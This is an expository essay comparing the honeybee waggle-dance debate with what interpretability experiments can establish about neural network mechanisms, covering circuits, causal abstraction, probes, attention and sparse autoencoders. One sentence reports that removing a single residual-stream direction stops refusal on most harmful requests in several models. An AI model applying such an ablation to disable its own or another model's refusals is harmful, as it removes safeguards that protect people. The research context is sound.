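A bee that knows only the food's distance and direction from the hive cannot find the food from an unfamiliar starting point. It also has to work out where it is and where the food is in relation to that. Menzel interprets the dance as giving recruits a location, which they place in their memory of the landscape. The dance explanation therefore now includes two rival hypotheses, one that recruits get a flight instruction from the dance and another that they get a location. Both predict the same flight for a bee that starts from the hive, but they predict different flights if the bee is moved, just as dance and odor predicted different places when Gould used his lamp.

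Landgraf and colleagues used radar to track bees that had followed a new robot, RoboBee, made of sponge wrapped in plastic. Over 13 days they filmed 80 occasions on which a bee followed the robot for at least three waggle runs. Only six of the followers carried number tags, and the team tracked four of those bees on eight flights. One bee had fed only at feeder FA, 200 m from the hive. It followed 31 waggle runs indicating a second feeder, FB, which it had never visited. It then flew to FB, found nothing, and went on to FA. A second bee knew FB and followed 47 runs indicating a place 30° to one side of it. It started out between the two and then turned toward FB. A bee that had hardly followed the robot flew to the feeder it already knew.

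The researchers call these numbers anecdotal. The first flight is still informative, because it is hard to see what else would have sent that bee to FB. The second could be a compromise between the robot's direction and the bee's memory, or a somewhat crooked flight to a familiar place.

### Bees that follow a dance and ignore it

RoboBee's followers faced a conflict between what the robot indicated and what they remembered. Bees in an ordinary hive often face the same conflict, because many that follow dances are experienced foragers with feeding places of their own. In *Informational conflicts created by the waggle dance*, Grüter, Balbuena and Farina (2008) studied what such bees do when a dancer indicates an unfamiliar place but carries a food scent they know from somewhere else. The bees relied on their own memory in 93% of cases, even when they had followed the dance thoroughly, for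 five or more waggle runs.

Some bees follow a dance closely, smell the dancer and then fly to a place the dance did not indicate. Smell evidently does affect them, by reminding them of a known patch. This supports the critics only in part, because the 93% figure applies to experienced bees when a familiar scent competes with an unfamiliar location. Reviewers who quote the figure do not always mention that second condition. The figure does not show what a bee does when it has no relevant memory.

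Hasenjager, Hoppitt and Leadbeater (2020), in *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees*, studied bees whose memory of a feeder no longer led them to food. In each of four colonies, they trained two groups of foragers, each to a different feeder. The feeders had the same scent and were both 200 m from the hive, but in quite different directions. On the test day, they left one feeder empty. The bees that had been using it could then discover the other feeder from nestmates still collecting there.

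Inside the hive, the researchers recorded whenever one of these bees followed a dance for the full feeder, touched a returning forager with its antennae, or sampled nectar from one. They then asked which kind of contact best predicted the order in which bees arrived at the full feeder. By their estimate, dance-following accounted for 93.4% of the 56 recruitments (95% confidence interval 76 to 98%), antennal contact for 4.6%, and nectar samples for 0.1%. The 93.4% figure is close to the one from 2008 only by coincidence, and the two support opposite conclusions. All three kinds of contact mattered for bees returning to a feeder they already knew.

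This study was observational, so the correlation may partly reflect a bee's eagerness to find new food, which could make it both follow more dances and search harder. However, the number of waggle runs a bee had followed predicted its arrival better than the total time it had spent in contact with dancers. This suggests that eagerness is not the whole explanation, since one would expect this pattern if each run gave the bee another reading of the location. The correlation alone would not persuade me, but after Gould's lamp experiments and the radar tracks there is little reason to doubt that bees can use the dance, and the question here is only how often they do.

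The two studies are compatible if bees use the location in the dance mainly when their own knowledge is missing, poor or out of date, as Grüter and Farina (2009) propose in *The honeybee waggle dance*. Hasenjager and colleagues cite an estimate that only 12 to 25% of dance-following leads bees to a new place. The rest prompts them to check or return to one they already know.

This also helps explain why, as Hasenjager and colleagues note, a colony usually brings home about as much food as before when experimenters scramble the direction in all its dances. The likely reason is that the colony has other ways of finding food, which are good enough in many landscapes. The result alone therefore doesn't show that bees make no use of the direction.

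The University of Mainz's *Social communication in bee colonies* reports that bees lose interest in disoriented dances after a while. If so, when Wells and Wenner removed the direction from the dances by having foragers dance on a horizontal surface, the colony may also have learned to stop relying on dances. Recruits that find food by smell under those conditions do not necessarily do so in a normal hive.

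Bees can also follow a dance without using the location it indicates. *In search of behavioral and brain processes involved in honey bee dance communication* (Ai and Farina, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fed foragers either octopamine or dopamine, two substances that carry signals in the insect brain. Bees that got octopamine followed fewer dances and relied more on their own memory. Bees that got dopamine followed more dances than untreated bees but did not use the indicated locations significantly more. Seeing a bee follow a dance therefore does not show that it will go where the dance indicates, and for decades observers had little other evidence.

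### How precise the dance is

Von Frisch thought a recruit could fly "with certainty" to the right flowers. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurement so far in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*. They wanted to see which way a bee intends to fly before smells, landmarks or other bees can correct its course.

The researchers first trained foragers to a feeder at the end of a 12.4 m tunnel lined with a random black-and-white pattern. Bees judge distance by how much of the scene streams past their eyes, so the short flight felt like several hundred meters, and the foragers' dances indicated that distance. The researchers then caught both these foragers and new recruits as they left the hive and put them into a second tunnel, which forced them to fly 2 m in a direction up to 45° away from the food. A camera under the exit filmed which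 way the bees turned when they came out. They were out of view within about a second.

The recruits' bearings centered on the place where the feeder would have been, whether the tunnel bent left, bent right or ran straight. Individual bearings were widely scattered, though, and some were off by more than 90°. The bearings of foragers that had visited the feeder many times were scattered almost as widely.

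Part of the scatter probably starts with the dancers. Nearly all of the 24 foragers whose dances the team analyzed made at least one or two waggle runs that pointed more than 60° away from the food. *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* (2026) finds that dancers with fewer followers indicate both direction and distance less precisely. This is evidence that the dance is a signal, against the old suggestion that the code is merely a by-product of an insect's nervous system, like the trembling of a moth that has just landed. The finding isn't decisive, because the precision of a by-product might also vary with the dancer's excitement.

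A bee that flies 200 m with a 30° error in direction ends up about 100 m from the food dish. With a 60° error, it ends up 200 m away, no closer than when it left the hive. Such bees could plausibly search for many minutes or give up.

The tunnel study may exaggerate the scatter, however. With Michelsen's model bee, about 80% of the counted bees came to one of eight baits. If their scatter had been as wide as in the tunnel study, many more should have reached the baits on either side, which smelled the same. Perhaps badly aimed bees reached no bait and so weren't counted. Or perhaps a bee that has just been caught and put into a tunnel needs more than a second to settle on its course. The existing data do not distinguish between these explanations.

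They also cannot quite show whether the bees were resuming a compass direction or heading for the location of the food. After a 45° detour, a bee resuming its original direction has to turn back by 45°, while one heading for the food has to turn by 52°. The bearings are so scattered that this 7° difference is hard to detect. Individual foragers that went through several different detours seemed to converge on one spot, which favors the location, but Hadjitofi and colleagues say they would need more examples to establish this.

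### Dance first, odor last

In *Communication Between Honeybees* (2022), Jürgen Tautz proposes a three-phase model in which recruits use both dance and odor. In the first phase, the dance sends them toward roughly the right area. In the second, they search there. In the third, close to the food, odor and the presence of other bees lead them to it. Hadjitofi and colleagues consider their results consistent with the first phase. They also cite evidence that an odor can draw a bee up to 60° off its course, which would be enough to correct the course of many of the badly aimed recruits in their study.

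The model is close to what von Frisch believed, but without his certainty. It is also consistent with most of what his critics found, including that almost no recruits came to unscented feeders and that recruits still find scented food when the dances have no readable direction. It is inconsistent with the claim that recruits make no use of the dance.

It also suggests why the dispute lasted so long. For decades researchers counted bees at dishes, and whether a bee reaches a dish depends heavily on the last phase of its flight, when smell matters most. The dance has most of its effect in the first half-minute, which nobody could observe until radar could track a bee.

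## What theory says experiments can establish about a mechanism

Counting more recruits at dishes could not have settled the bee dispute as long as the dance and the foragers' odor led to the same place. Theorists have similarly asked which kinds of data can distinguish between which explanations of a neural network, and how much data that takes. An explanation is identifiable if the available kind of data could, in principle, distinguish it from its rivals. If it isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't help.

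### Two pathways that are each enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a very small network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

The plausible circuits are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. A common test of a circuit is to disable everything outside it, here by setting the other node to 0, and check whether the output stays the same. All three circuits pass. Each node still carries X to the output when the other is set to 0.

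Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. It eliminates {A, B}, the only candidate that describes the whole network, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Nothing can break the tie, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Setting one node at a time does separate the candidates. The table shows the network's actual output and what each circuit predicts.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
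| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting B to 1 changes the output, so {A} is not the whole circuit. Setting A to 1 rules out {B} in the same way.

A researcher could still misread an intervention. When X is 1, removing either node leaves the output at 1, because the other node still carries the signal. Someone who kept only the nodes whose removal changes the output would keep neither, leaving an empty circuit that outputs 0 whatever X is. Philosophers call this overdetermination, when several causes are present and each would have been enough. Claude's two routes from Dallas to Austin may be an example.

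Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the interventions as well as the network. If at least one candidate fits perfectly, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect fits but never enlarge it. Until someone sets A or B separately, the right conclusion is "A, B or both", and a method that reports just one of these does so arbitrarily. The interventions needed in this example are easy to see. In a large network, a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right interventions there as an open problem.

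### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, so they asked which way the network used.

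They tried two common strategies, one of which starts with the network. They looked for circuits that still computed XOR after every other neuron and connection was removed, and then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit. A reading was consistent if each neuron's activation, taken as 0 or 1, matched what its gate would compute from the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

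The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and search the network for neurons that carry its intermediate variables. Researchers test those neurons with an interchange intervention, copying their activations from a run on another input and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to assign the variables to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

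These totals overstate the disagreement. The whole network is a perfect circuit, so some of the 85 contain others. The researchers also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a variable might well pass through several places on its way to the output. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both passed a perfect interchange test.

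The problem got worse as the networks grew. Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Interchange interventions seem to leave far fewer possible explanations than a circuit's behavior does, as expected from the two-pathway example, but the two counts aren't strictly comparable because the searches covered different kinds of explanation.

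Choosing the sparsest circuit also left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody knows whether the problem is as bad in language models, because listing all their candidate circuits isn't feasible.

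Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful for prediction and control. This is reasonable for the interventions a researcher has already tried. But rival explanations predict different results for at least one other intervention, and they can't all be right about it.

### The cost of certifying a claim

Even when an intervention can separate two explanations, its outcome may vary between inputs, so a researcher needs repeated trials. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the minimum number of trials.

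Their calculation builds on the likelihood ratio. The ratios of independent trials multiply, so their logarithms add. When one of the hypotheses is true, the average logarithm per trial is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

A claim usually has many possible falsifiers. For example, "these three attention heads carry the answer more than 90% of the time" is false if the true rate is 89%, 50% or anything else up to 90%. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, when the researcher divides the trials among the available interventions in the best possible way:

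D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w(a) × KL(outcomes of a under θ, outcomes of a under θ′) ]

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, a is an intervention, w(a) is the share of trials that use it, and the sum runs over all available interventions.

Suppose a researcher accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim. The evidence then has to reach a likelihood ratio of about 1/α, so a procedure that is sure to establish a true claim in the end needs, on average, at least

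log(1/α) / D*

trials. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01 nats, the minimum is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 interventions. If D* is zero, no number is enough. He and colleagues also prove that as α gets very small, an experimenter who adjusts the choice of interventions along the way can get down to this minimum without knowing anything about the mechanism beforehand.

The first three rows of the table use the invented figures for the Dallas question. In these rows, two-step reasoning (H1) is the true hypothesis and direct recall (H2) is its only rival.

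| Outcome | Probability under H1 and under H2 | Nats per trial | Minimum trials at α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer to an ordinary question | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Answer changes after an intervention | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.76 | about 2 |
| The same, if damage alone often changes the answer | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.37 | about 8 |
| An intervention that barely separates the hypotheses | 0.57 and 0.50 | 0.01 | about 300 |

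Sometimes D* is exactly zero because of limits on what the experimenter can observe. He and colleagues built two networks that give identical outputs for every input at a chosen delay. One has four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a simple chain with no feedback. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit produces odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

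Recordings can also fail to distinguish between mechanisms. In another of their networks, two units are hidden from the experimenter, and each responds to its inputs with some fidelity between 0 (it ignores them) and 1 (it follows them perfectly). Recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the two fidelities, so fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 produce the same recordings as 0.8 and 0.4, however long the experimenter records. Setting one hidden unit by hand, even once, reveals the difference.

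In other cases D* is small because the truth lies close to a threshold. If the claim is that a success rate is above a threshold τ, and the true rate is above it by a small gap Δ, then

D* ≈ Δ² / (2τ(1 − τ))

The gap appears squared because KL is zero when the gap is zero and can't be negative, so it curves upward from there like the bottom of a bowl. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of interventions needed. Similarly, a poll needs four times as many respondents to halve its margin of error. In one network that He and colleagues tested, reducing the gap from 2 percentage points to 1 raised the theoretical minimum from 1,260 interventions to 5,230, and raised the median number their method needed from 5,810 to 22,500.

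### Circuits of different sizes

He and his colleagues applied this to the size of circuits. They ran interchange interventions, which copy the activations of a set of parts from one run into another. They defined circuit size as the number of parts in the smallest set for which this makes the network give the first run's answer more than, say, 90% of the time.

Researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, but their circuits differed in size. Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four.

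Language models differed as well. In the indirect-object identification task, a model given a prompt that introduces Anna and Tom and ends with "Tom handed the ticket to" should continue with "Anna". OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three attention heads at the 90% threshold. Five models with the same architecture, trained identically except for the random seed, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, three of the five needed two heads and the other two needed three, although all five were at least 98.9% accurate.

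These results confirm that accuracy does not determine the circuit, but a difference of one head isn't evidence of a different algorithm. The best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time in one model and 90.5% in another, so whether the models have the same circuit size depends on the threshold chosen. One model's circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed. The interventions also replaced heads only at the last word of the prompt, so they test which heads deliver the answer there but provide little evidence about how earlier parts of the model computed it.

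The same claim can take far more interventions to certify for one model than for another. "Two heads are enough at the 90% threshold" was true of all five models, but certifying it took a median of 528 interventions for a model whose best pair succeeded 96.3% of the time and 72,728 for the model whose best pair succeeded 90.5% of the time. Estimating the success rates from a batch of prompts takes less work but is riskier. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method endorsed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

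The number of interventions needed to establish a claim depends heavily on the claim's logical form. A researcher can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one such set, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. For a small Qwen2.5 model recalling the capitals of countries, the first claim took 100 interventions, while ruling out each head on its own took 800 and ruling out every pair took 114,148. Claims containing the word "only" usually require ruling out every alternative in this way.

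He and colleagues then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, registering each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need before the test. They certified 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough", using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. A high success rate was to be expected, because they chose claims that a pilot study had already suggested were true. The more useful result is that the number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time.

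They also certified, with 120 to 200 trials per model, that removing a single direction from the residual stream prevents refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests in five of the models. Establishing this strong causal claim doesn't require knowing what the direction represents.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

It is harder to certify that a network carries out a particular algorithm, because someone first has to say which activations correspond to which variables. The theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, defines when such a translation succeeds. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm:

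translate(result of intervention i in the network) = result of translate(i) in the algorithm

This condition puts no limit on how complicated the translation can be. An example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows why that matters. The input is four bits. L is whether the first two are equal, R is whether the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if L and R agree. One circuit computes L and R and compares them. Another computes L, but gets the final answer F from all four bits in a single step and copies it to the output.

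The second circuit has no part that computes R. But R is 1 exactly when L and F agree, so a researcher who can define variables freely can "find" R there. The researcher can also intervene on R by setting F to the value that gives the desired R. The output will then be what the first circuit would give, so under this translation the two circuits are the same.

Requiring each variable to have its own separate set of neurons would rule out the trick, because R uses the part that already stands for L. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is located, which is one reason to add this requirement. But it is too strict for real networks, where different concepts usually share neurons. Researchers therefore first convert the activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment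 map, swap the coordinates that are supposed to carry the variable, and then convert back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that gives the right answers fits any network that solves the task. The proof needs some fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has an activation that would lead to it. Roughly speaking, the inputs can then be recovered from the activations, and from the inputs one can calculate what the algorithm would answer after a swap. A sufficiently complicated map can use this like a lookup table and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer.

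This also happens in practice. The researchers tested untrained Pythia language models with random weights on indirect-object identification. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a complicated enough map, interchange interventions agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time, even though untrained models cannot do the task.

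A success that is certain whether or not the network uses the algorithm has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the network uses it. Wells and Wenner's appeal to unmeasured odors had a similar weakness.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, to which the proof does not apply. Most researchers already use linear maps, often just rotations of the activation vector. In the Pythia experiment, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the method detects something real, but the authors say they can't justify this intuition formally. Allowing only linear maps would also mean missing any information that networks represent nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that they represent some information this way.

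Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched the one-billion-parameter Pythia model for a rule that no English speaker follows: use "is" after a man and "are" after a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They found a linear map with which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as the rule predicts.

The map combined two unrelated directions in the model's activations into a single coordinate. One direction distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and the other pushes the model toward singular or plural verbs. Ordinarily neither affects the other, but with the map, copying the gender also moved the activation in the direction that controls the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

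The same thing can happen with a more plausible rule than the one about gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an earlier benchmark had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B might do so too. The researchers found a map that seemed to locate the carry. When they used it to copy the carry value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64, the model answered 81 instead of 91. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions had about as little effect. The model apparently doesn't need this "carry" to add, although other parts might have compensated for the loss.

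*Parasite Features* also describes a geometric check. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. One genuine feature they tested was whether the subject of an ordinary English sentence is singular or plural. Activations from singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those from plural sentences lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the two parasites, the original activations all lay in a neutral region in between. The groups differed along one direction, but the output changed along a perpendicular one. This pattern is a useful warning sign, but the check only works for features simple enough to plot.

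Another reply is to test whether the map works on new cases. Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers have long worried that almost any physical system could count as performing almost any computation if the mapping is loose enough. They argue that generalization and prediction offer the most productive approach to deciding which maps to allow. The Pythia experiment offers some support. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with entirely different names, as a lookup table would.

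Generalization isn't a complete answer either, because the parasite features worked on sentences and sums held out from training. The new cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that matters for the hypothesis. Identifiability would not solve this problem, because even if only one map fitted an algorithm to a network, that map could still be a parasite.

### When two interpretations count as the same

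If many explanations fit a network, researchers need a way to tell which of them really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can apply this criterion to two models without knowing what algorithm either uses.

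Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so their method creates a sample. It starts with two models and makes variants of each by altering parts that lie outside its circuit and so should not affect how it does the task. It then checks whether each model's internal activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

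where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant, out of two comparisons per round. If the models are always closer to their own variants, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, as one would expect if the models were interchangeable, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six transformers whose algorithms they knew, because they had written them by hand. Each transformer decides whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They then made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Variants of the same transformer scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting method and one counting method averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to measure degrees of similarity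 between algorithms as well as exact matches.

The evidence is weaker for real language models. On indirect-object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits. But models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations alike whatever algorithm they use. Family and algorithm vary together here, much as food type and distance did in von Frisch's garden. A more convincing test would compare models from one family that are known to use different algorithms.

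Using the method also requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so researchers must first find the right circuit. The answer also depends on how detailed the interpretations are. Every accurate model implements the interpretation "the model computes the right answer somehow," so at that level of detail all accurate models are equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be, given how similar the models' activations are. These limits become looser as the interpretations become more abstract, so similar activations are informative only about interpretations specific enough to rule out most networks.

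## Evidence from reading a network without changing it

Researchers usually get an idea of which part of a network to overwrite by running the network on ordinary inputs and examining its activations. They may train probes, look at attention patterns, or break activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder. These methods can find information inside a network, but they can't show that the network uses it. Similarly, von Frisch could read the honeybee dance without knowing whether bees could read it too.

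### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, labels each with the property (say, whether a word is a noun), trains the probe on them, and measures its accuracy on new examples. Researchers usually take high accuracy as evidence that the layer represents the property, and often as evidence for the stronger claim that the network uses it in its computation.

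*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used probes to look for the bridge entities in questions with up to four steps. There were 100 possible entities at each step, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time. At the last token of the prompt, the probes found all the bridge entities needed for the answer. Earlier entities appeared in shallower layers and later ones in deeper layers, as we would expect if the model reasons in steps.

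But a probe can succeed for other reasons. Barez and colleagues point out that it may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself while relying little on the network.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this second risk on ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

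| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the second can learn almost any labeling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

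*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. A probe with a high control score can therefore memorize, but it may not have done so on the real task.

Researchers still use such controls, now often to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. On a scale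 where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position can't explain. But no control of this kind can show whether later layers use what the probe finds.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model used the information by removing it and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words in a text, and deleted the directions the probe used. They then trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

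| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes easily found phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to establish much.

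The result also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as it is during BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for removing random directions. So BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word.

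Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that deleting only the direction the first probe used, as many researchers do, can leave the information in the network. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the network reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it doesn't depend on y.

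Jiang found the same problem in trained networks. A small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, yet a new probe was 100% accurate, as the old one had been before. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. Deleting a single direction in one of them had reduced its accuracy by only 0.02%. Probes also worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so a peak in probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a network uses information.

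### Attention weights

For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed at those positions. Researchers often display the weights as a heatmap over the text and treat it as evidence that the highlighted words caused the model's output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks with one attention layer, mostly on classification tasks. In one example, a network gave a movie review a 1% probability of being positive and put a high weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output. They found a set that emphasized "was" and left the probability at 1%. Shuffling the weights at random changed the probability by a median of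 only 0.6 percentage points.

Their test shows that different attention weights can produce the same output, so a heatmap can't establish that "waste" determined the output. But the test doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant, because a recurrent network mixes information from neighboring words into each word's vector. The vector at "was" may already have contained the negative meaning of "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and when they used a simpler network without it, the rank correlation between attention weights and a measure of each word's influence on the output rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on movie reviews.

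Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative attention weights separately for each text, and that no trained model had produced them. They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. On movie reviews, one model was as accurate as the original, with substantially different attention weights. This supports Jain and Wallace, although the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

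Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, so those datasets aren't useful for testing whether attention explains anything. On hospital notes, retraining with a new random seed alone changed the weights considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights there less surprising.

In the test that most favored attention, they gave fixed weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out important words, they should help this model too. On movie reviews, where a perfect score is 1, the simpler model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the original network's weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ from that network. The original weights clearly contain information about which words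 matter in a review, but they may still give a wrong account of how the original network classified it.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train models with alternative attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such weights may therefore be easy to find mainly in classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that a yes-or-no classifier reduces a whole text to one number, which many sets of weights can produce.

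The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that a plausible account of a decision could count as an explanation, while Jain and Wallace wanted to know what had caused the output. Only the second kind of explanation helps to decide between rival mechanisms.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find directions that each stand for one concept, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

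x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, or feature, that stays the same for all inputs. Each z is the strength of that feature on the current input, which the autoencoder computes from x. In the standard version, training minimizes

squared error of the rebuilt vector + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where no z can be negative. The second term pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. The dictionary is much larger than the vector, with 73,728 features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B in a typical case. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers usually take a dictionary with clear labels to support the hypothesis that these features are the units the model computes with.

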